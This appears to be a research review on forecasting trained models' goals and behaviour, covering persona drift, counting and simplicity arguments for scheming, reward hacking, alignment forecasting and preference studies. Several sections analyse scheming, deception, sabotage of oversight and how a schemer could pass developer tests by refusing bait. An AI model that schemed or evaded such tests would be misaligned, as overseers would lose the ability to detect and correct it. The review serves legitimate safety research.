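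Position on the Assistant Axis only partly predicts behaviour. Lu and colleagues gave the models a role in the first turn of a conversation and asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. That leaves at least 73% of the variation between first turns unexplained. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis seems useful as a warning sign, but predicting behaviour also requires knowing which character has replaced the Assistant.

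### Training on good traits

If a bad character can spread from one subject to others, a good one might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They wrote realistic conversations in which a model had to show traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare under pressure. They mixed a small amount of this data into ordinary reinforcement learning and compared the result with a model trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computation.

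The model trained on good traits did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, which covered deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), harmful advice and other problems. The improvement was broad, but many of the evaluations measure related things, so they aren't 53 independent tests. When the researchers trained the model only on conversations about health, it also improved on evaluations outside health. When they left health and science out of the training data, it still improved on health.

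This is the counterpart of bad medical advice leading to general misalignment, but the comparison is inexact. Training on the health conversations directly rewarded honesty and openness to correction, whereas insecure code doesn't directly demonstrate a wish to harm people. It's therefore less surprising that honesty about health carries over to other subjects. The result supports the idea that traits generalise across subjects, but it doesn't show that the model moved to a single "good" type.

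Prompts to play a harmful character were also less likely to make the trained model behave badly, while it responded to helpful instructions as well as before. It was more resistant to fine-tuning on bad medical advice too, especially outside health. The comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning, so the benefit may come from reinforcement learning itself rather than from the good traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two will take further work.

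Reinforcement learning may also produce behaviour that no persona explains. Networks that start from random weights can learn superhuman chess without seeing a human game, so they cannot be drawing on characters from human text. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give models more room to develop goals outside any persona, although they did not find the persona account less useful during 2025, when post-training grew a lot. Unlike models trained on bad advice, the model in Wang and colleagues' experiment with reward hacking on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but its deception and sabotage of oversight increased. So even models with bad training do not all become misaligned in the same way.

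### Drift in long conversations

A model can also leave its usual character without further training. Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The three models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing help, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama's replies eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

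Such a state differs from the attractors of training, which a training run reaches by changing the weights. In a conversation the weights stay the same and only the text changes, so a new conversation starts from the default character again. The fact that many conversations drift in the same direction therefore doesn't show that many training runs would end in the same solution.

It's also unclear whether the drift is an attractor in its own right, meaning a state that the model tends to stay in or return to. Suppose the model's position on the axis after each turn is

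new position = a·(old position) + (1 − a)·m,

where m is the position that the latest user message alone would produce. If the model has drifted to −10 and the user switches to a coding question with m = 10, then a = 0.9 leaves it at −8, while a = 0.1 brings it back to 8 at once. Only the first case would resemble a state that is hard to leave.

The evidence suggests that the position of a model's reply depends mostly on the latest user message, not on where the model was before. Lu and colleagues, who drew this conclusion, found that the content of that message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position. Requests for practical help kept the models near the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe their inner experience moved them away. But a user's next message also depends on the model's last reply, so user and model can still push each other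 further from the Assistant. A more direct test would be to change the subject in the middle of a drifting conversation and see how quickly the model returns.

Lu and colleagues also found a way to limit the drift without changing the weights. *Activation capping* changes a layer's internal values h to

h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If h·v is already above τ, nothing changes. If it is below, the formula moves it up to exactly τ. Applied to several layers of Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful answers to prompts that impose a harmful character by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

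Drift and fine-tuning may nevertheless involve some of the same directions inside a model. Marks and colleagues describe work by Chen and colleagues, who found directions for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy that were active whether a prompt or fine-tuning induced the trait. If so, fine-tuning on bad advice could shift a model's default behaviour in the same direction that a conversation can, but the shift would persist into the next conversation.

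## Can arguments from simplicity tell us what goals a trained model will have?

Research on personas studies models that already exist. Other researchers try to predict a model's goals before it is trained, using general facts about which solutions training tends to reach. They focus mainly on *scheming*, in which a model behaves well during training only because this helps it pursue some other goal later. A scheming model and a well-intentioned one could give the same answers throughout training, so which one a developer gets depends on the inductive bias and can't be settled by the training data.

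Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argued that scheming, which he calls deceptive alignment, is the default outcome of machine learning. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined the arguments at greater length and gave a gut estimate of roughly 25% for the probability of scheming. His estimate assumes a model that makes plans to achieve goals and knows it is in training. To scheme, such a model must also care about what happens after the period that training rewards, and conclude that scoring well now will bring it, or other AIs, more power later.

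### Two arguments for expecting schemers

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the general pattern of a counting argument: if there are many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely. Applied to scheming, in Carlsmith's version, it goes like this:

1. A model that isn't scheming gets high reward only if it has a fairly specific goal, such as the one its developers intended.
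2. A scheming model can get high reward with almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training serves them all.
3. So there are more possible schemers with high reward than non-schemers with high reward.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The second premise is true only if scheming works as a strategy, which Carlsmith doubts. Training keeps adjusting a schemer's weights, and these adjustments may change its goal too. Since schemers behave equally well in training whatever their goals, the reward would not stop the goal from drifting. Behaving well in training would then fail to protect the goal that motivated it.

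Carlsmith also hesitates over the step from 3 to 4. Even if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may eat Mexican food because he likes it better. Carlsmith therefore puts more weight on a "hazy" version of the argument, in which there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so we should take that possibility seriously unless someone can explain why training would avoid schemers.

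Hubinger's simplicity argument divides a model into a picture of the world, a planning procedure and an objective:

1. Every model that does well on hard and varied tasks needs about the same picture of the world and the same planning procedure, so models differ in complexity mainly through their objectives.
2. A non-scheming model has to specify the intended objective, or a reliable pointer to it, which takes more code as that objective gets more complicated.
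3. A scheming model can have any long-term objective, including a very simple one, and work out what its trainers want while it runs.
4. Training favours models that take less code to specify.
5. So if the intended objective is complicated enough, training will favour a schemer.

Carlsmith points out that "simple" here means that the algorithm takes little code to write down. None of the experiments on frequencies or ranks measured code length directly.

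### The same count applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that by the same reasoning, neural networks should never generalise. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data. Far more functions fit the training data but behave arbitrarily elsewhere, so by the counting argument we should expect training to find one of those.

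Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all 992 problems has more than 430 million digits. Practically all of these functions fail on new problems, yet the trained networks generalised.

Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, so an inability to represent them doesn't explain why ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded mistakes on held-out data. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where chance was 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though many bad solutions were nearby in parameter space.

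Belrose and Pope criticise the *principle of indifference*, the rule that outcomes are equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. What the rule implies depends on how one divides up the outcomes. A die has six faces but countless possible orientations, and treating every orientation as equally likely would make the die no more likely to rest on a face than on a corner, which almost never happens. If the outcomes are "schemes" and "doesn't scheme", the rule gives scheming a 50% chance. Without this principle, they see little reason to expect scheming and put its probability at 0.1% or less.

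They think this also defeats the hazy version, since there seem to be many ways to overfit too. But the success of neural networks is mainly evidence that training doesn't produce functions whose outputs on new data are unrelated to the pattern in the training data. A schemer's behaviour would have a consistent explanation, because it would pursue the same goal before and after training. Knowing that networks generalise doesn't tell us which of two orderly solutions they will learn.

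### Counting parameter settings instead of functions

Several commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay, some citing Hubinger, object that it counts the wrong things. Simple functions tend to correspond to more parameter settings, so a count of settings or programs needn't predict overfitting.

The earlier example of a single neuron with two inputs and three random parameters shows the difference. Suppose the only training example is that the inputs (0, 0) should give "no". The neuron can compute seven functions that fit:

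| Function | Share of the functions that fit | Share of the parameter settings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 14% | 55% |
| "Yes" only if both inputs are 1 | 14% | 3% |
| The other five together | 71% | 42% |

If the right function is "always no", counting functions makes a wrong one look likely, while counting parameter settings makes the right one the most likely. This answers the comparison with overfitting. But if the right function is "yes only if both inputs are 1", counting settings makes it less likely than counting functions did. Counting settings instead of functions helps the intended solution only if that solution takes up a lot of parameter space.

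We can do the same with goals. Suppose 20 bits of a model determine its goal. The intended goal requires ten of them to have particular values, and the other ten make no difference, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings produce this one goal. Scheming requires four bits to have particular values, which make the model pursue something in the long term, and the other 16 specify what that something is. This gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 settings, each with a different goal. The second row shows what happens if scheming needs 13 particular bits instead of four:

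| Bits the intended goal requires | Bits scheming requires | Schemers to non-schemers, counting goals | Schemers to non-schemers, counting settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 65,536 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| 10 | 13 | 128 to 1 | 1 to 8 |

Counting goals favours schemers in both cases, but counting settings favours whichever solution leaves more bits free. One commenter calls the counting and simplicity arguments "two sides of the same coin", which is true in this example. So having many possible goals is not enough to make scheming likely. We also have to compare how much each kind of model must specify, and nobody has measured this for a real network.

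Even with those numbers, the forecast would depend on the assumption that training resembles a random draw from the parameter settings that fit the data. That assumption is doubtful for language models.

### How much would a simpler goal save?

Carlsmith doubts that schemers gain much of a simplicity advantage from having simple goals. Any capable model will already understand what its developers want, so the intended goal only requires a pointer to a concept it already has. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, it can label each with 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, the average pointer takes up at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

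A schemer also has to do extra reasoning, both to conclude from its own goal that it should behave well and to keep checking whether it is time to stop. Carlsmith supposes that a network can perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input and that this reasoning takes ten of them. That is about 0.1% of its computation, a disadvantage he thinks outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. Hubinger agrees that speed counts against schemers. But a model that writes out its reasoning before answering can take many more steps, and Carlsmith says it isn't clear how his calculation applies to such models.

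The comparison also assumes that training favours simplicity because simpler solutions free up capacity. If training is instead more like picking parameter settings at random, each bit that a solution leaves free doubles its odds. Saving 50 bits would then multiply the odds of getting a schemer by about 10¹⁵, even though 50 parameters are a negligible part of the network. So how much the saving matters depends on how the simplicity bias works.

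Training could still overcome large odds in favour of schemers. Carlsmith points out that if there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, 100 training updates that each ruled out half the remaining goals would offset this. But training can select against schemers only if they earn less reward, for instance because their extra reasoning leaves less computation for the task.

If training strongly favoured simple goals, and the simplest long-term goal happened to be maximising the amount of hydrogen, we would expect schemers with that goal, even if hydrogen never mattered in training. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions. One could reply that concepts used often in training are easier to turn into goals, but this would favour the intended goal too.

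Hubinger considers the path training takes as well as simplicity. He leans slightly towards the view that all runs end in the same simple solution, citing grokking and the work by Mingard and colleagues. But the outcome may depend on the path a run takes, for which he cites the 100 BERT models by McCoy and colleagues. In that case, he expects a model to start with rough goals, such as collecting things that look like gold coins, and to learn about its own training before those goals are accurate. Gradient descent could then improve the model's score either by gradually correcting its goals or by making them long-term, which would give the model its own reasons to do whatever training rewards. Hubinger thinks the second change is shorter and raises the score sooner. Carlsmith objects that gradient descent changes a model in tiny steps, each of which has to raise the reward, and a slightly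 more long-term goal may not raise it at all.

### Which motivations does training reinforce?

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) start from reward instead of simplicity. They define a *motivation* as a computation inside a model that favours actions expected to lead to some result. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to rewarded actions. To predict which motivations will survive, they draw a causal graph that runs from the model's actions, through reward, to its influence once people use it. They then ask whether pursuing a given result would cause training to strengthen the motivation to pursue it.

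Suppose developers reward a coding model for passing tests and for a good score from a second model that grades its work. If some of the tests contain mistakes, a model that only wants to write correct code will lose reward on them. Three other kinds of motivation could earn the maximum:

| Motivation | What the model pursues | Why training would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Reward, or something closely tied to it, such as being deployed | Pursuing reward raises reward |
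| Scheming | A later result, such as more paperclips in the long run | Deployment would help, and reward leads to deployment |
| A "kludge" | Many narrower things, each in its own situations | Together they produce the rewarded behaviour |

The intended motivation is missing from the table because the reward is flawed. A trained model could still have that motivation, since training rarely pushes a model all the way to the maximum reward.

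When several motivations would earn the same reward, inductive bias can affect which one training produces. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that simplicity may favour fitness-seeking and scheming, because one general motivation covers every situation. Scheming has an advantage over fitness-seeking in that many different long-term goals could lead to it. Speed favours fitness-seeking over scheming, and may favour a kludge of motivations over both. They do not say how much weight each consideration should get. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) also describes reward-seeking as a simple goal that needs no extra reasoning about how to reach some further end.

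They compare the process to Bayesian updating. As an illustration, suppose each training episode multiplies the odds between two motivations by e^(0.01·d), where d is the difference in the reward they earn. The odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the intended motivation over reward-seeking, but reward-seeking earns 0.05 more per episode. After 10,000 episodes, the intended motivation is still ahead by about 7 to 1. After 20,000, reward-seeking is ahead by about 22 to 1. But if a schemer and a reward-seeker earn exactly the same reward, training never changes the odds between them.

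Real training differs from this because it can only reinforce behaviour that the model tries. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish training without exploiting flaws in their rewards because they never found them. Developers also test models and change the training if they dislike the results. For example, they might offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept and reveal itself, whereas a schemer that wants to be deployed would have a reason to refuse. If developers can't recognise schemers in other ways, such tests could make scheming more likely to survive.

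Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that the approach has limits. If each change to a model depends heavily on what it learned earlier, one graph cannot represent the whole of training. Their definition of a motivation is also broad enough to describe any behaviour, as a collection of motivations to do exactly what the model does in each situation. Someone therefore has to choose a shorter list of candidates before making a forecast. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), adds that the approach leaves out how a model's motivations might change when it reflects on them.

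### The coin at the end of the level

The most relevant experiments study *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a trained system remains capable in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent could earn full reward by aiming either to reach the coin or to go right. It learned to go right, and the mistake became visible only when the coin was somewhere else.

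A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that the agent learned to go for the coin when the researchers placed it randomly in a couple of per cent of the training episodes. Countless strange strategies would also have fitted those episodes, such as collecting coins only in the positions seen in training. The agent didn't learn one of those, which is hard to explain if every strategy that fits is equally likely.

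The experiment is much weaker evidence about scheming. The agent did not model its own training, so it could not have behaved well in order to get something later. The remedy worked because going right earned less reward in the new episodes. A capable schemer would collect the coin wherever the researchers put it during training, so more varied episodes might not reveal its real goal.

Mallen and Shlegeris cite later evidence from language models. One model, studied by Anthropic researchers, exploited flaws in its rewards when coding but behaved as intended in chat. This looks more like a kludge than one goal that applies everywhere. They also report that Claude 3 Opus rarely schemes, but when it does, it schemes for animal welfare in some situations and for long-run harmlessness in others. But it may always care about both, with each situation bringing out only one.

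So scheming can occur in a real model, which makes it hard to dismiss as an artefact of counting. But animal welfare and harmlessness are familiar human concerns, not the shortest goals to write down. This fits Carlsmith's doubts about schemers whose goal is hydrogen. It also suggests that the content of the training data may be a better guide to a schemer's goal than simplicity.

### Do low-level biases say anything about goals?

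All these arguments go from biases that researchers can measure, such as a bias toward low frequencies, to concepts such as "goal" and "honesty". Quintin's example of a network that likes geese shows how hard that step is. The result in the 20-bit example depended on assuming that a particular part of the model stores its goal, and real networks may have no such part.

Belrose and Pope argue that a goal is just a convenient summary of how a system behaves. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes operations and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Avoiding lawsuits is the system's internal objective, but with enough proposals to choose from, it might select a plan to clean the operating room forever and never operate. It would not blackmail administrators, because the classifier never learned to score such plans highly. The internal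 objective would therefore be a poor guide to what the system does. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

Carlsmith accepts that a model's goals are quite likely to be a tangle of habits and impulses, and thinks this would make it harder for training to turn the model into a schemer by changing one part of it. He also concedes that the best version of the simplicity argument compares how easily a model can turn different concepts into goals, and that our ordinary sense of which goals are simple doesn't help us make that comparison.

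But we don't need to assume that a model has a goal stored somewhere to ask whether it will behave differently after training. Belrose and Pope discuss a frog that snaps at flies, which are also small black dots. They see no exact fact about whether it is aiming at flies or at dots. This makes no difference where all the dots are flies. If someone moves the frog to a place with dots that aren't flies, it will either snap at them or not, and we can't tell which from its past success.

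The gap between low-level biases and behaviour also weakens arguments against scheming. Belrose and Pope argue that a bias towards low frequencies makes schemers unlikely, because a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it can get away with scheming. But language models learn to reverse their answers when "not" is added to a question, which is also a small change to the text. If a model has an internal feature that tracks whether it is being tested, its behaviour could change smoothly with that feature and still change abruptly with the text. To predict whether the bias would prevent scheming, we would need to know how the model represents the signs that it can get away with it.

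## How well has a trained model's behaviour been predicted in advance?

Researchers disagree about what a goal is, so forecasts about a model's goals are harder to check than forecasts about its behaviour. Researchers have forecast behaviour from the training data before training starts, from smaller models or early stages of training, and from quick tests of the finished model. Each forecast has to beat a simple baseline, such as assuming that the new model will behave like earlier ones.

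### A result that people did not expect

The insecure-code experiments gave the researchers a rare chance to test human forecasts, because they could ask people to predict the result without revealing it. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, says in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that people in "a little survey" did not expect the result, and that he knows of no theory that had predicted it.

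Evans gives no numbers, and researchers are more likely to run such a survey when their result is strange, so the survey doesn't show how well people forecast the effects of fine-tuning in general. It does suggest that the persona account was fitted to emergent misalignment after the result was known. Evans adds that repeated training runs on the same data produce models that differ in how misaligned they are, so a forecast made from the data alone can at best give a probability.

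### Scoring the data with persona vectors

*Persona vectors* are directions inside a model for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers can find one from a plain-language description of the trait alone. The model answers a set of questions, sometimes told to show the trait and sometimes told to avoid it. The persona vector is the average of the model's internal values over the answers where it was told to show the trait, minus the average over the answers where it was told to avoid it.

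Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, used these vectors to score training data before any training. For each prompt in a dataset, they compared the answer in the data with the answer the model would have given by itself:

score = average of (h(answer in the data) − h(model's own answer))·v,

where h stands for the internal values and v is the persona vector, scaled to length 1. Suppose the model has two internal values, which average (3, 1) in "evil" answers and (1, 1) in the others. The difference is (2, 0), so v = (1, 0). If an answer in the data gives (2.5, 4) and the model's own answer gives (1.5, 0), the example scores 1. The second internal value changes a lot but doesn't count, because it has nothing to do with the trait.

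"Persona Vectors" reports that, in two fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, datasets with higher scores led to stronger traits. It also reports correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 between a model's shift along a persona vector and the trait in its answers. That shift can be measured only after fine-tuning, so these correlations don't measure forecasting, although they are sometimes taken that way. Vectors for the wrong trait still gave correlations of 0.34 to 0.86, so part of the relationship reflects a general change for the worse. The method treats a trait as varying continuously and doesn't assume that models fall into types.

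### Forecasting thousands of fine-tuning runs

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy, which gave over 5,000 questions for forecasters. Each question is whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will cause a statistically significant increase in a given failure, and a larger one than harmless fine-tuning does.

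To measure a failure, they used 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one bad option. In one, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the bad option praises the plan.

In their own forecaster, a language model searches the dataset and writes a report on what is wrong with it. The next step uses that report to score how coherently the data push towards each failure. The highest of these scores measures "broad spillover", the data's strongest push towards any kind of bad behaviour. A simple statistical model then combines four signals: the score for the failure in question, the spillover score, how often that failure appeared in earlier runs, and how often the model chose the bad options before fine-tuning.

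The researchers tested it on the five most capable models, using datasets that were also new to it. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a case with the failure got a higher forecast than a case without it. The Brier score is the average squared error of the forecast probabilities, so lower is better.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The same forecast of 22% every time | 0.50 | 0.172 |
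| Each model forecasting its own change | 0.448 | not given |
| Best of 17 leading models, given only a prompt | 0.653 | not given |
| Inkling, an open model trained on earlier outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| The four signals, combined statistically | 0.801 | 0.134 |

The failure appeared in about 22% of test cases, and I calculated the first row from that share. A constant forecast of 22% for every case would get a Brier score of 0.22 × 0.78 ≈ 0.172. The best forecaster reduces this error by about a fifth. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well when it had the same signals, but its probabilities scored worse than the constant forecast.

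Chen, Lee and colleagues also tried plain extrapolation. One forecaster was a language model shown how weaker models had behaved after fine-tuning on the same data, and another took a majority vote among such models. Both did worse than the combined signals. This is encouraging because it means that reading the data helped beyond knowing how other models had responded to it.

The statistical model relied almost entirely on the spillover score, which correlated at 0.79 with the number of different failures that appeared after fine-tuning. The researchers based this score on the finding that a broadly misaligned persona drives emergent misalignment. Of the forecasts for large language models described here, this one comes closest to using a solution type. But its only type is "generally bad", which doesn't distinguish a sycophantic character from a malicious one.

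The researchers also had the benefit of hindsight. They designed the spillover score after others had discovered emergent misalignment, and they tested it on the same 16 failures as in the earlier runs, whereas the people in Evans's survey had to foresee a kind of failure that nobody had seen before. Chen, Lee and colleagues suggest testing whether forecasts work for unseen failures by withholding some failures from the forecaster, but they haven't done so yet.

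Good forecasts should also help developers clean their data. When the researchers used the signals to remove examples from UltraChat, a real collection of training conversations, the resulting models chose fewer bad options on multiple-choice questions. In long simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, fine-tuning raised misalignment by 0.09 with the filtered data and 0.13 with the unfiltered data, but the error bars overlapped. The forecaster may have learned to predict multiple-choice answers better than behaviour in open conversation. All the datasets had about 1,000 examples, and none of the runs used reinforcement learning.

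Chen, Lee and colleagues describe two other methods from 2026 that, like persona vectors, forecast changes from a model's internal activations. One averages the activations that a dataset produces and adds the average to the untrained model's activations as it runs. The other uses tools such as sparse autoencoders to find out what preference training would teach. Neither works on models with private weights, which include many of those in the test, so we don't yet know whether looking inside the models would have given better forecasts on these questions.

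A forecaster could correctly predict a model's overall rate of misalignment and still be wrong about what the model will do. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight behaviours separately and found that fine-tuned models with similar overall rates can differ markedly in which behaviours change. One behaviour can also shift a lot even when the overall rate is low.

### From small models to large ones

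Developers routinely forecast only one result of training, the loss. Losses usually fall along a smooth curve as models get larger and train on more data, so developers can fit the curve to small models and extend it to larger ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate forecast of GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's pass rate on most of the problems in a programming test, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation.

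The same report describes a trend that reversed. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge from the odds whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of whether it won. Earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 did very well, so extending the earlier trend would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published data and found that performance on specific tasks improved predictably with scale in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

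Forecasts are more accurate when the task is only to pick the better of two models. In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 text collections to test whether small models' results predict which collection is best for a larger model. The ranking of 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted the better of two collections for 1-billion-parameter models about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the eight curve-extrapolation methods they tried picked the better collection more often with the same amount of computation.

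Abilities that seem to appear suddenly are harder to forecast, because the small models all score close to zero. In 2024, Snell and colleagues partly solved this by fine-tuning small models on the task, which made the ability appear at smaller sizes, and extrapolating from there. In some cases they could predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. Forecasts of loss have covered much larger increases in computation. Where runs of the same size fall into a successful and an unsuccessful cluster, as in the addition experiments, a forecast from one run per size also depends on which cluster each run happens to fall into.

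All but one of these forecasts extrapolate from the scores of small models to those of large ones, without using any information about how the models solve the task. The exception is the formula for in-context learning, which predicts the balance between two known strategies later in training.

In the grammar experiments, the loss looked the same whichever rule a network was learning, so extending the loss curve from an early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved part-way through training) could not have revealed the rule. Chen, Lee and colleagues have so far only proposed using early checkpoints to forecast misalignment in pretraining and reinforcement learning, where completing a run is expensive.

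### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

Once a model is finished, the cheapest test is its accuracy on data like the training data. Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared hundreds of image classifiers on familiar test images and on images from somewhat different sources. For many pairs of datasets, the models lay close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(unfamiliar accuracy) = a·Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b.

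The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where gains are harder to make. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. For example, if a = 1 and b = −0.5, accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% on familiar data correspond to about 78%, 87% and 97% on unfamiliar data.

This prediction extrapolates from other models and doesn't require knowing how they were built or trained, since networks with different architectures and training procedures often lay on the same line. Drawing the line usually requires labelled examples of the unfamiliar data, but Baek and colleagues found in 2022 that the labels are sometimes unnecessary. When accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of networks agree with each other tends to follow nearly the same line, and agreement can be measured without labels.

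Miller and colleagues already reported that the relationship was much weaker for tissue samples from different hospitals and for some kinds of artificially corrupted images. Sanyal and colleagues showed in 2024 that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can even reverse the relationship. A network that uses irrelevant features to memorise the wrong labels becomes more accurate on familiar data but less accurate on other data.

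The line also doesn't help much in comparing runs that do equally well on familiar data. The 100 BERT models by McCoy and colleagues were almost equally accurate on ordinary sentences. If they followed a line with a = 1 through their average on the misleading sentences, their accuracy there would differ by little more than one percentage point, but it differed by up to 66. Predicting these differences requires knowing what kind of solution each run has learned.

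### Do a model's preferences predict what it does?

Researchers can also ask a language model what it prefers and then check whether it acts accordingly. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, presented a study of this, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked five leading models to choose between 72 entities, two at a time, and to rank 36 of them directly. The rankings from the two methods had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, so the preferences were consistent.

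They then tested the models in separate conversations, without telling them to act on their preferences:

| Behaviour | Correlation with preferences |
|---|---|
| Recommending which of two entities should get a donation | 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Dividing $100,000 between entities | 0.80 to 0.91 in all five models |
| Refusing less often to give donation advice about preferred entities | 0.57 to 0.83 in all five models |
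| Answering reading questions correctly when this earns a donation for the entity | Positive in two models (0.55 and 0.64), negative in one, no clear link in two |

The first result is impressive as a forecast but not very surprising. Choosing a preferred entity and choosing one for a donation are similar tasks. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. The refusals are more informative, because the models were not choosing between entities when they declined to answer.

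The effect on the reading questions is tiny, although the correlations look substantial. In the model with a correlation of 0.64, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more right answers out of 9,427. The correlation can be high even when the differences are too small for a user to notice, because it measures how consistently accuracy follows the ranking.

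Slama and colleagues also gave the models longer tasks that required tools, including computer security challenges. They found no significant differences between the five most and five least preferred entities, but the two sets of tasks had only 53 and 16 tasks, so they could have missed small effects. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the study doesn't show what a model would do if it planned to act on its preferences.

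Other studies of preferences suggest that forecasts work best when the test closely resembles the behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking of outcomes to some of the choices of seven models. The ranking correctly predicted other choices of the same kind 94.4% of the time on average. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used answers to questions about preferences to predict play in the last round of several games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff, while errors about the other player's payoff varied with the game and the model.

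### Asking a model about itself

Questionnaires take even less effort. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 language models two kinds of questionnaire. One measured the "Big Five" personality traits and contained general statements, such as one about being a cautious person. The other was based on the psychological *theory of planned behaviour* and contained questions about a specific action, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a certain game.

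In humans, broad traits rarely have correlations above 0.20 with specific behaviour, while stated intentions reach about 0.47. An earlier finding that models don't act as they describe themselves might therefore have been due to the choice of questionnaire. The researchers compared the two questionnaires on four behaviours, first with the questionnaire and the task in one conversation. On the three behaviours other than implicit bias, the best correlations for Big Five traits were only 0.06 to 0.07. The specific questions did much better, but part of this link disappeared when the task came in a new conversation:

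| Behaviour | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in the two kinds of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The last column shows why. Whether a model gave in to social pressure in one conversation was unrelated to whether it did so in the other, although its descriptions of itself stayed fairly consistent. The questionnaire had apparently influenced the behaviour it seemed to predict. Implicit bias hardly depended on the conversation, so its link to the questionnaire answers remained, but the link was negative. Models gave more stereotyped responses when they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. Someone who knew this could still use the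 answers to predict bias, but taking them at face value would give the wrong prediction.

The correlations compare each model with itself under 54 combinations of settings and question wording. They measure whether a model's behaviour changes along with its answers, not whether the one that claims to be the most honest of the 11 actually is. The averages also hide large differences between models. With separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation overall, at 0.65 and 0.66. In Qwen 235B, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

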